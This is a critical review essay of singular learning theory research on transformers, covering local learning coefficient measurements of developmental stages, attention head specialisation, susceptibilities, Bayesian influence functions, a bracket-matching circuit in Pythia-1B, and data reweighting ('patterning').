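Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained two networks and estimated the LLC at many checkpoints. The study first appeared as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* and grew partly out of Farrugia-Roberts's small grant.

One network was a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. The other had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems. Each problem gives a series of examples produced by a hidden rule, with some noise, and the network must predict the next answer. The rule changes from problem to problem, so the network has to infer it from the examples.

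The researchers divided training into stages by smoothing the LLC curve, plotting it against the logarithm of training time, and drawing a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal parts during each stage.

| Network | Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
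| Language | 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use the position of tokens |
| Language | 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning appears |
| Language | 5 | From 17,000 | None found |
| Regression | 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
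| Regression | 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final layers go to zero |
| Regression | 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | 5 | From 320,000 | None found |

The LLC fell in the third language stage and in the third and fourth regression stages.

Some of these boundaries would have been easy to miss without the LLC. The loss clearly shows the regression network's first two boundaries but not the later ones, and the language model's boundaries are much harder to see in the loss. Simpler measures of how sharply the loss curves around a solution detected only one of the regression network's four boundaries.

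The stages were also fairly consistent across training runs. The researchers trained each network five times with different starting weights and batches. The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time, but the last language stage split into multiple stages in three of the runs.

SLT gave the researchers a quantity to measure, the LLC, and a reason to look for plateaus in it. It didn't predict how many stages there would be, when they would begin, or what the networks would learn in them, so the researchers had to find these by experiment. The order of events in the language model was partly expected, because earlier work had found that transformers with no attention layers learn pairs of tokens, one-layer ones learn slightly longer patterns, and two-layer ones form induction heads. The new result was that a single network goes through a similar sequence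 during training, and that its LLC levels off roughly when one kind of learning gives way to the next.

It is hard to say how impressive this match is, because the researchers chose which changes to look for after drawing the boundaries and didn't compare the match with what randomly placed boundaries would have given. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve has to be. To their credit, the researchers reported two stages in which they found nothing. The word "drives" in the title is stronger than the text, where they call the evidence preliminary and leave it to future work to establish a causal connection.

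Measuring the LLC is also difficult for a large dataset, because the value of nβ in Watanabe's theorem is so high that SGLD needs tiny steps and very long runs. Hoogland and colleagues therefore calculated nβ from the batch size instead, which gives about 22 for the language model. All four studies used values below about 150, so in effect they measured the LLC as if the network had seen at most about a thousand examples. This is the higher temperature at which Vaintrob thinks the measurements are useful but singularities need not control them.

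### From phase transitions to developmental stages

In the February 2024 progress report, Timaeus qualified its original hypothesis in light of these results. The transitions were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", so the team borrowed the term "developmental stages" from developmental biology. In the regression network, for example, the fourth stage lasted 194,000 steps, longer than the first three combined. Timaeus also wrote that it predicted that enough of the important structure forms in such stages, but not necessarily all structure.

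One can read this as a hypothesis corrected by data. SLT's definition of a phase transition concerns the posterior and doesn't specify how many SGD steps the matching change in training should take. The researchers expected a sudden jump by analogy between the two. When the experiments didn't support this expectation, they dropped it within months and told their donors. A research programme ought to behave this way, and Gleave later said he had expected roughly this of the team.

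On a less charitable reading, the new claim is much harder to refute. Researchers can look for a sudden transition and not find one, but a stage is any period between two pauses in the LLC curve, so the stages cover the whole of training and everything a network learns has to form in one of them. Almost any LLC curve with a few bends would give some stages. The phrase "enough important structure" is also as vague as the 2023 list of ways the agenda could fail.

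I think both readings are partly right, and they apply to different things.

The change of name was justified, but no equally specific prediction replaced the old one. The revised hypothesis could still be proved wrong if important changes regularly happened in the middle of stages, or if the LLC moved in a direction inconsistent with the theory. Later studies provide evidence on both possibilities.

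### One attention head at a time

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same language model, measuring each of its 16 attention heads separately with two variants of the LLC. In one, the sampler changes only one head's weights, so the result reflects that head's complexity. In the other, the researchers calculate the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of on the training data.

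The researchers classified the 16 heads by function. Two attend to the previous token, one to the current token, and two are induction heads. The other 11 mainly help predict common phrases, which may have gaps between their words.

The heads' LLC curves started out similar and diverged during training, and heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves. A standard clustering algorithm given only the curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their types. In the second layer, heads with simple tasks, such as continuing repeated sequences or matching brackets, ended with lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many phrases. These results fit the link between low LLC and simplicity that Skalse thought SLT had assumed, but they come from a handful of heads.

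The theory didn't predict any of these groups. The researchers acknowledge that it wasn't obvious beforehand how a head's LLC would relate to its function. They also chose the number of clusters by eye, with only eight curves in each layer. As a better test, they trained the model three more times and sorted the new heads into the groups from the first run. The method put most heads in the right group, with a few exceptions, such as a previous-token head that it classified as a current-token head.

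The researchers did make some predictions. Code is full of repeated names and syntax, so they expected the induction heads to have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary text, and heads for phrases that are rare in code to have a lower one. Both predictions held, but they were fairly safe, since almost any measure of a head's importance should show the same pattern.

The next, riskier prediction was that one of the two induction heads had specialised in patterns common in code. The two heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but this one had a clearly higher LLC on code. The researchers disabled each head in turn and looked at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. The passages affected by disabling the head with the higher LLC on code contained more punctuation and special characters.

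The LLC also led the researchers to a new finding. From about the third stage, the first-layer phrase heads seemed to lose information about simple phrases. The researchers guessed that these heads had begun to help second-layer heads with harder patterns. To test this, they blocked the first-layer heads' contribution to one second-layer head that matches brackets. From about the point in training they had predicted, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets. By the end of training, it made little difference for brackets that weren't nested.

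These results support the LLC as a tool, since other methods confirmed what it suggested, but they are weaker evidence for SLT. Disabling each head and recording how much the loss rises usually takes less compute and separates several of the same head types. One version of that method ranked the heads at the end of training in almost the same order as the LLC. A researcher could therefore accept most of these findings without accepting SLT's claims about singularities.

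### From a general rule to memorised tasks

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to testing the switch from simple to complex solutions that the theory predicts. The researchers again used regression puzzles, but controlled how many different rules, or tasks, a network saw in training.

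Each task is a set of eight hidden weights. Each puzzle has 16 examples of one task, and each example gives eight numbers and an answer, which is their weighted sum plus some noise. The researchers trained 24 transformers for 150,000 steps, each with 2.65 million parameters and the same initial values. The networks trained on collections ranging from one task to 32,768, except for the last, which got a new task in every puzzle.

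A network can do well by memorising all the tasks in its collection and checking which ones fit the examples so far. It can also do well by using ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the weights from the examples and works equally well on tasks the network has never seen. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but this advantage shrinks as the collection grows.

Other researchers had already discovered the main phenomenon, so SLT did not predict it in advance. Raventós and colleagues had found that networks trained on few tasks memorise them, while those trained on many learn ridge regression. Panwar and colleagues had noticed that networks trained on an intermediate number first get good at new tasks and then lose the ability.

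The theory suggested how the LLC should change with the number of tasks, which nobody had measured. If networks pass through ridge regression on the way to memorising, even though it is less accurate, it should be the simpler solution, with the lower LLC. With very few tasks, networks memorise straight away, which would make sense if memorising is then both simpler and more accurate. So as the number of tasks grows, the LLC of the memorising networks should start below that of ridge regression and then rise above it.

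Carroll and colleagues found this crossing at roughly the number of tasks where the detour through ridge regression begins. As they expected, the detour lasted longer with more tasks.

| Tasks in training | Step with the best performance on new tasks | Strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | Memorising |
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising, after a detour through ridge regression |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising, after a detour |
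| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising, after a detour |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising, after a detour |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |
| 32,768 | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

This is the best evidence in the four studies because the researchers used the theory to predict an unknown quantity from known behaviour, and the measurement could have contradicted the prediction. Three smaller architectures gave similar results.

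According to the theory, every network should eventually memorise its tasks, given enough data. However, networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression until training ended, and the researchers reached no firm conclusion about why. The networks may have been too small to memorise so many tasks, or they may have lost the ability to change late in training. They may also have needed more steps, though networks near the threshold did best on new tasks at around step 30,000, long before training stopped.

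The LLC of the memorising networks also stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, when it should have kept growing. During training, the LLC jumped at the switch to memorising only in some of the networks with fairly few tasks. With more tasks, the jump was faint or missing, possibly because a general fall in the LLC late in training hid it.

The theory also gets the timing badly wrong if taken literally. With 64 tasks, the network began to move away from ridge regression after 9,200 steps, or about 9.4 million puzzles. Ridge regression needs around eight examples to determine eight weights, whereas a network that has memorised 64 tasks can usually identify the right one after two or three. Their squared errors therefore differ by roughly one, averaged over a puzzle. To balance that gap after 9.4 million observations, the two LLCs would have to differ by about 590,000, almost half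 the maximum possible value for a network of this size. A real Bayesian learner would almost certainly have switched far earlier.

Carroll and colleagues don't make this claim literally; they treat training time as only loosely similar to the amount of data, and propose that some unknown principle involving both the loss and the LLC governs training. That is a reasonable guess, but it means the experiment supports the order of events and not the formula. Other theories also predict that networks learn simple solutions before complex ones, though each defines complexity differently. For a related task, researchers have explained the same kind of detour without SLT, for example by assuming that networks learn to use the examples faster than they learn to memorise.

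### When the loss and the LLC fall together

The fourth study, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, is a problem for the theory, although Einar and Jasmina Urdshals present it as support for the idea that networks prefer simple solutions. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50.

The network learned to sort within the first few hundred steps. At first, both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each head handled separate ranges. The LLC fell during this change, even without weight decay, which shrinks weights during training and might have forced the network to become simpler. The result held across three runs, apart from small differences in the number of ranges.

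SLT didn't predict that the heads would divide the work. The researchers placed the stage boundaries partly by eye, using the heads' weights as well as the LLC. They note that the rule used by Hoogland and colleagues would not have separated out the period when the heads overlapped. The LLC also fell slightly in a network with only one head, so the division of work may not explain the whole fall when there are several heads.

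The study's most specific prediction came from the researchers' own analysis of the network, which suggested that the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the training lists affected how the heads specialised. Numbers that are closer together are harder to tell apart, so the researchers reasoned that smaller gaps would require each head to cover shorter ranges and separate the numbers within them more sharply. They varied the average gap more than tenfold, and the length of the ranges grew roughly in proportion to it. When the gaps were small and varied little, the heads stopped dividing the numbers between them, and one copied all the numbers while the other made small corrections.

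The loss fell while the heads specialized, so by Murfet's test the LLC should have risen, but it fell too. The LLC also fell in the third and fourth stages of the regression network, while performance on typical inputs kept improving. Taken at face value, these cases are a problem for SLT because they contradict the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis from the toy-network study.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories don't account for the falling LLC and call it an open problem. They note that the free energy formula does allow the LLC to fall while the loss stays the same. Carroll and colleagues add that the smaller terms in Watanabe's formula might allow such a transition. But the loss fell in these stages too, so the smaller terms would have had to count strongly against the better solution at first.

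The LLC is properly defined only at a local minimum, and networks in the middle of training are rarely at one. Defenders of the theory could also point this out, but it applies just as much to the stages in which the LLC rose as expected. They could instead argue, quite plausibly, that SGD takes a long time to find some solutions that a Bayesian learner would prefer immediately, but then these stages aren't phase transitions in SLT's sense. That is hard to reconcile with Timaeus's statement in February 2024 that the transitions in the two transformers were consistent with Bayesian ones.

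### Publication and replication

Early in 2025, Timaeus said this work had verified three basic predictions of SLT: networks learn in stages, the stages correspond to structures in the training data, and changes in the local geometry of the loss reveal the stages. Psychologists were already discussing stages in neural networks in the 1990s, long before this research agenda began, and the theory of deep linear networks explains some of them without SLT. The third prediction is the most distinctive, and the four studies support it, at least for small transformers.

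The study of attention heads was a spotlight paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The other three papers were still under review when Timaeus wrote its summary, although the first had won a best paper award at a 2024 workshop.

None of the four studies is an independent replication of another. Hoogland co-wrote three of them and supervised the fourth. The studies also shared some early funders. Lightspeed Grants supported Carroll's work on the first study, and the LTFF paid for part of the research on list sorting.

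The closest thing to a replication gave a mixed result. Hoogland and colleagues found the third language stage, in which the LLC falls, in all five of their runs. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model three more times, some of the runs didn't have that stage, though the LLCs of the phrase heads always began to fall after the second stage. Other groups could check this with little computing, because the code is public and Hoogland and colleagues needed only about two hours on one of Google's AI chips to estimate the LLC throughout training for the repeat runs.

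## Measurements on public language models

Hoogland, Carroll and their colleagues trained their own small transformers for these studies. To find out whether their tools also work on larger models, Timaeus and others used public ones, especially EleutherAI's Pythia family. These models range from 14 million parameters to several billion. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints for each, so researchers can follow a fairly large model through training without paying to train it. But because the run has already happened, they can see that two things rise together but not whether one causes the other.

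### Scaling the estimator

In early 2025 Timaeus wrote that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Those concerns were memory, the number of samples and the choice of settings.

Sampling takes more memory than training. Timaeus found that the usual ways of splitting a model and its data across several chips kept memory use manageable, and concluded that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

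The number of samples was a more serious concern, because a model with a billion parameters has a billion directions to explore. In practice, a few hundred samples from a handful of separate runs, called chains, often gave consistent results even for large models, which Timaeus called "a remarkable empirical fact". Consistent results can still be wrong, because chains that start from the same point and stop early may agree only because they haven't had time to spread out.

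Trying every combination of settings would also take too long on a large model. Timaeus used a separate step size for each parameter, an idea borrowed from the training algorithm RMSProp. This approach performed best in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark.

The claim about compute seems right. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip to estimate the LLC of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They ran four chains of only 100 steps each.

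The accuracy of these estimates can't be checked directly, because nobody knows the true LLC of any Pythia model. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues listed these values as unrealistic. They couldn't use the value of β in Watanabe's theorem because the estimates became unstable, so they set nβ to 30, which is roughly what the theorem would prescribe for 150 examples. They also used different step sizes for different models. They therefore compared estimates only between checkpoints of the same model, and hoped that any error would stay about the same throughout training.

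### Compressibility

Urdshals and colleagues wanted an independent check on these estimates. A simple solution still works after small changes to its weights, so its weights should need less precision to store than those of a network with a high LLC.

They gave this idea a theoretical basis in the minimum description length principle, which judges a model by the length of a message that describes the model and then uses it to encode the data. Urdshals and colleagues proved that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by the complexity penalty from the free energy formula, plus a bounded amount. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. They called the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

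In the main experiment, they rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. They then looked for the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original level. A less formal argument suggested how many bits per weight this should take:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters and ε is the allowed rise in loss.

The LLC and the number of values needed rose together. Their relationship was almost linear over a wide range of checkpoints, where a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

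This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Urdshals and colleagues fitted the lines to selected checkpoints and left out everything after step 90,000 because EleutherAI's training runs seemed unstable there. More importantly, the LLC estimates and the number of values needed both rise during most of training, so many other steadily rising quantities would probably fit well too. They acknowledged that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves.

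The results also don't test the size of the predicted effect. With λ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but rounding needs at least one bit to distinguish two values. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, whereas the reported fits use the number of values, and bits grow with the logarithm of that number.

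Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced large weight matrices with products of thinner ones, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the relation flattened late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight had roughly the expected effect. Adding equal noise to every weight gave more complicated results, and removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

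A stronger test would require training new models for the same length of time on different data and comparing them, so that training time couldn't explain the result.

### Susceptibilities

The LLC gives one number for a whole model or for one of its parts. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a finer measurement, the susceptibility, which describes how a part of a network would respond to a small change in the training data. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

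Suppose a network learned from a data distribution q, and one replaces a small share h of it with other data q′, such as computer code:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

Let φ be some property of the network and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the posterior. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as one starts to mix in the new data:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

Baker and colleagues showed that this equals a covariance under the original posterior:

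χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L′ is the loss on the new data and L the loss on the old. The second form makes the method practical. One set of samples around the trained network is enough to estimate the response to many different changes, without any retraining.

They set φ to the rise in the network's loss when only one component's weights move. φ's average is closely related to that component's LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the component's complexity changes with the data. They also calculated the susceptibility for single tokens by replacing L′ with the loss on one token in its context.

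The sign of the susceptibility depends on what the component does. If a head helps to close brackets, disturbing its weights will tend to raise the loss on closing brackets whenever it raises the overall loss, so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues took negative values to mean that the head promotes a token and positive values to mean that it suppresses the token.

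They first tried this on the small language model from the earlier studies. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, calculated how every head responded to every token, and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The strongest pattern explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The heads therefore responded mostly alike and differed only in the small remainder, but the method still separated the induction heads from the heads for common phrases.

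The researchers already knew these groups, so this was a successful check against a known answer. Susceptibilities for single tokens had very little correlation with the loss on those tokens, or with how much the loss changed when the researchers disabled a head. This shows that the measurement isn't just a version of a standard one that takes more compute, but it also means that disabling heads can't easily confirm conclusions drawn from susceptibilities.

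In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues grouped tokens by how the components of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model responded to them. Half of the groups matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in the 70-million-parameter model. A sparse autoencoder is a standard interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. The groups also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

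A match for half the groups is encouraging because the two methods work very differently. The agreement between model sizes is harder to interpret. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the groups might reflect patterns in that text even if the models process those patterns differently. Observing more checkpoints wouldn't settle this, but researchers can use susceptibilities to choose training data and test whether the model changes as predicted.

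### Bayesian influence functions

A related method asks which training examples affected a particular answer. The classical tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how some property φ of a model would change if one training example counted slightly more:

IF = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*)

Here ℓ is the loss on the training example, ∇ is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights w*. The formula requires H to have an inverse, but in a singular model it has none because the loss doesn't curve in some directions. Engineers usually add a small constant to H to get around this and then approximate the result, since the full matrix is too large to calculate for a big model.

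Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaced the single set of weights with a distribution over nearby weights. The influence is then again a covariance:

BIF = −Cov(ℓ(w), φ(w))

If φ is the loss on a test question, a negative value means the two losses tend to rise and fall together, so giving the training example more weight should improve the answer. To estimate the covariance, researchers sample around the trained model, as they do for the LLC, and record both losses at each step.

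In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". In Inception-v1, an older image classifier, their method and a leading classical method ranked similar or identical training images as the most influential. These examples show that the results are sensible, but people can easily find meaning in hand-picked pairs.

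The retraining experiments are better evidence than results that merely look plausible. Kreer and colleagues predicted how changes to the training data would affect a model, retrained it, and compared the results. They reported that their method at least matched the best classical methods and often beat strong competitors.

The method also takes less computation for some purposes, because it needs no compute-heavy preparation and can calculate the influence of every token on every other token at once. The classical method is more efficient for many queries about whole documents, because it can reuse its preparation. Kreer and colleagues acknowledged that their sampler might be biased, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the temperature and the strength of the pull towards the trained weights.

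Results from the influence function and the susceptibility are not strong evidence for Watanabe's theorems, because the covariance formulas come from general statistical physics and hold for regular models too. In a regular model with enough data, the Bayesian influence function is approximately the classical one. SLT gave the researchers a reason to avoid the Hessian, but the success of these methods doesn't show that singularities control what a large network learns.

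### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a more demanding test. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they asked whether the geometry around a model's weights agrees with what its parts do. They work outside Timaeus and acknowledge funding mainly from American government agencies and technology companies. The largest model they cite with SLT measurements has nine billion parameters, slightly short of the tens of billions that Timaeus had hoped to reach in 2025.

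The task was closing nested brackets, which has a known solution. In a string such as ( [ ] ), each closing bracket must match the most recent one that is still open. A simple program can do this by keeping a list of open brackets. Pythia-1B, with about a billion parameters, learned the skill only partly. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was correct at about 60% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal at that point. When only the four closing brackets were considered, its top prediction was correct 86% of the time.

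Ji and colleagues first identified which parts of the model do this, without using any geometry. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately, for a total of 144 components. They switched the components off one by one, restored them step by step, and traced what information they passed on. They found a circuit of 26 components that encodes the brackets, keeps track of the open ones, reads off the type needed next, turns it into a closing bracket and shapes the final prediction.

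They confirmed this with interventions on new strings. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61% to 15%. Removing equally large, randomly chosen parts of the same signals left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Their main measure was the Fisher information, which describes how quickly the model's predictions change as the weights move. For each direction in which a component's weights can move, it gives a curvature, μ. If the loss is an exact parabola in every direction, the LLC estimate for a component is

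q = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

where the sum covers all the directions, τ plays the part of nβ, and r sets how far the weights may typically move. When τr² is small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, called the Fisher trace. When τr² is large, every steep direction adds about ½, however steep it is, so the estimate becomes a count of constrained directions. The count is closer to what λ means in SLT.

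To measure what a component does, they set its output to zero and recorded how much the predictions changed. They then tested whether this effect changed at the same times during training as the component's geometry. They used a partial rank correlation, which controls for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. It is 1 if the two quantities always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. They used six checkpoints to choose settings and the other 148 for the results.

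| Geometric measure | Component's own effect | Median effect of all components | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

These are medians for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The main result is the 0.51 in the first row, and the value was positive for 97% of the components. The researchers repeated the measurement on 33 components with new bracket strings and got nearly the same result.

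But the second column shows that a component's trace follows the typical component's effect almost as well as it follows its own component's effect. Most of the agreement is therefore a trend shared across the model. A researcher can use a component's trace to tell when the model as a whole is changing, but can learn little from it about that component. The traces did carry some information specific to their components, because 82% of them matched their own component's effect better than they typically matched another's.

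The count is much more specific to its own component, but it hardly followed the growing effect of the components in the bracket circuit, where it would have been most useful. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained, so there was little new to count.

In their simple example, a component's output is s times a weight w whose trained value is 1. The excess loss is then ½s²(w − 1)², so λ is ½ whatever the value of s. If training raises s from 1 to 10, removing the component raises the loss 100 times as much, but λ doesn't change. The failure therefore doesn't contradict SLT, in which λ measures complexity and not strength, but it does count against using the LLC to watch a known mechanism grow. Ji and colleagues held the trace fixed when they tested the count, so the 0.09 means that the count adds little beyond the trace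 for these components. The two might still rise together.

The third measure, which the researchers call the gain Fisher, is how much the model's predictions change when one scales a component's output slightly up or down. It was by far the best predictor, but measuring it is nearly a small version of the experiment whose result it predicts. Once the researchers accounted for it, the Fisher trace added almost nothing to the prediction.

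The geometry of single components also did not capture redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer can partly compensate for one another, so disabling all of them often does much more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The sum of their traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of disabling them together (0.03). A measure of how pairs of components interact did slightly better than chance, with correlations of about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

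At the final checkpoint, ranking components by their estimated LLC gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. When Ji and colleagues disturbed all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their usual size, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. These estimates therefore depend on how the weights are scaled, although Lau and colleagues proved that the true LLC does not.

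### How far the sampler moves

The LLC is a local quantity, so a sampler that estimates it should stay close to the trained weights. Ji and colleagues checked whether plain SGLD does this in Pythia-1B. They defined a region in which the model keeps its predictions, with limits such as an accuracy change of at most two percentage points. They ran the sampler on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains each.

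| Sampler settings | Movement, relative to typical weight size | Chains ending inside the region | Full model's bracket loss (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own first settings, nβ = 1.77 | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard settings, small steps | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard settings, larger steps | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Extremely strong pull | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

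The standard settings are those of Timaeus's public software, with nβ = 636. In the first row, the model ended up almost as bad as one that guesses among all its tokens at random, which would have a loss of about 10.8. Leaving out the part of each step that lowers the loss raised the final loss only to 11.59, so the increase in loss came almost entirely from random noise.

If the pull is strong enough to keep the weights close enough, the loss hardly affects where the sampler goes, and the samples reflect the pull instead of the model. Ji and colleagues therefore drew small random changes directly and rejected any that left the region.

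A careful user would have noticed some of these failures, because the standard settings gave impossible negative estimates in at least 21 of the 24 cases. This happened partly because Pythia was far from perfect at closing brackets, so the sampler could improve the model as it moved away from the original weights. Studies that measure the loss on ordinary training text should have less of this problem. But the distance moved depended mainly on the noise, so choosing different text wouldn't keep the samples close to the original weights.

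The estimates from this wandering sampler still followed the gradual formation of an internal signal for the distance to the last open bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measures did. However, the correlation almost vanished for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. For the full model, the estimate had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the loss. If sampling ruins the model to about the same degree at every checkpoint, the estimate will rise simply because training has improved the model before sampling begins. This explanation worked less well after step 2,000, so it can't fully account for the estimates.

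The same concern may apply to the compressibility study. Urdshals and colleagues used the sampler with adaptive steps, which Ji and colleagues didn't test. But the LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 100 with nβ = 30 implies a rise of about 3.3 per token. The sampled models would then give the correct token about 1/28 of its original probability, on geometric average, so the measurement is hard to call local. Future studies could easily report the rise in loss next to each LLC estimate, so that readers could judge how local it is.

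### What SLT adds to curvature

Ji and colleagues also found that, within their region, SLT added almost nothing to ordinary curvature. At the smaller distances they tested, the loss matched a parabola to within a small fraction of a percent. The first correction beyond the parabola made up about 0.03% of the typical LLC estimate, even at the largest value of τr² for which they measured it. When the loss is a parabola, the formula for the LLC estimate is half of what the physicist David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

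This doesn't make the loss regular, since many directions have almost no curvature. But Fisher information also detects flat directions. SLT's more distinctive claim is about valleys that are flatter than a parabola but not completely flat, and Ji and colleagues found no sign that such valleys matter for the estimates in Pythia-1B.

Ji and colleagues' results also bear on Vaintrob's objection, because raising τ is like adding data. The count of constrained directions kept growing with τr², about fourfold for each tenfold increase up to a million and faster beyond that. The curvatures had no clear gap between steep and flat directions, much like the singular values that Vaintrob described in real weight matrices. A count that keeps growing with the chosen temperature can't be read as the model's λ, though the full LLC could behave differently, because they calculated the count from curvature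 alone and for one component at a time.

These results all come from one model and one artificial task, but Ji and colleagues present their work as support for connecting SLT with the study of circuits, provided that researchers sample only where the model's predictions are preserved.

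## Changing the training data, and the safety uses promised to donors

In a method Timaeus calls patterning, researchers use the theory to choose a change in the training data, predict its effect, and then retrain the network. This is a stricter test of the theory than measuring a finished model. Many donors hoped for some control over what a model learns, and patterning is the closest the researchers have come to it.

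### How patterning works

Wang and Murfet start from susceptibilities, which estimate how a property of a network would respond if one training example counted slightly more. Patterning uses the same numbers in reverse, to find data that would produce a chosen property. It has five steps:

1. Choose the properties to control, such as the LLC of an attention head, and write down the wanted change in each. This list is dμ.
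2. Train a network on the normal data and measure how each property responds to each training example. The results form a table, χ, with a row for each property and a column for each example.
3. Work out how much more or less each example should count. If dh is the list of changes in weight, the theory predicts dμ = χ dh for small changes, leaving out a constant factor. Solving for dh gives

   dh = χ⁺ dμ

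4. Multiply each example's loss by its new weight.
5. Train a new network on the reweighted data and check whether the properties changed as planned.

There are usually far more examples than properties, so many reweightings would have the same effect. The pseudo-inverse, χ⁺, gives the smallest. Suppose there is one property, and three examples have susceptibilities of 2, 1 and 0. The smallest reweighting that raises the property by 1 changes their weights by 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which has a total effect of 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. If all three susceptibilities were 0, no small reweighting would raise the property.

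The equation holds only for very small changes to the training data, which would rarely be worth making. It also describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas the new network learns by ordinary gradient descent. A retraining experiment therefore tests both approximations at once.

### Induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried to strengthen and weaken induction heads in the three-million-parameter language model used in earlier studies. The second-strongest pattern in the model's susceptibilities links these heads to repeated sequences in the text, so controlling the heads only requires changing the weight of the tokens that fit this pattern best.

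They multiplied the weight of those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks at each setting. Induction heads hardly formed at a weight of 0, but formed earlier and became stronger at weights of 2 and 4. Networks trained with the normal weight of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

Every change went in the predicted direction, but that direction was easy to predict. An induction head continues repeated sequences, so training is unlikely to produce one if predicting those sequences doesn't lower the loss. Wang and Murfet compared their networks only with normally trained ones, not with networks trained using a simple rule that finds repeated pairs of tokens and changes their weight. That rule would not have required susceptibilities.

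The change also had side effects. Without the repeated sequences, the heads responded differently to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, and all three kinds of reweighting raised the loss on ordinary text. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed for measuring.

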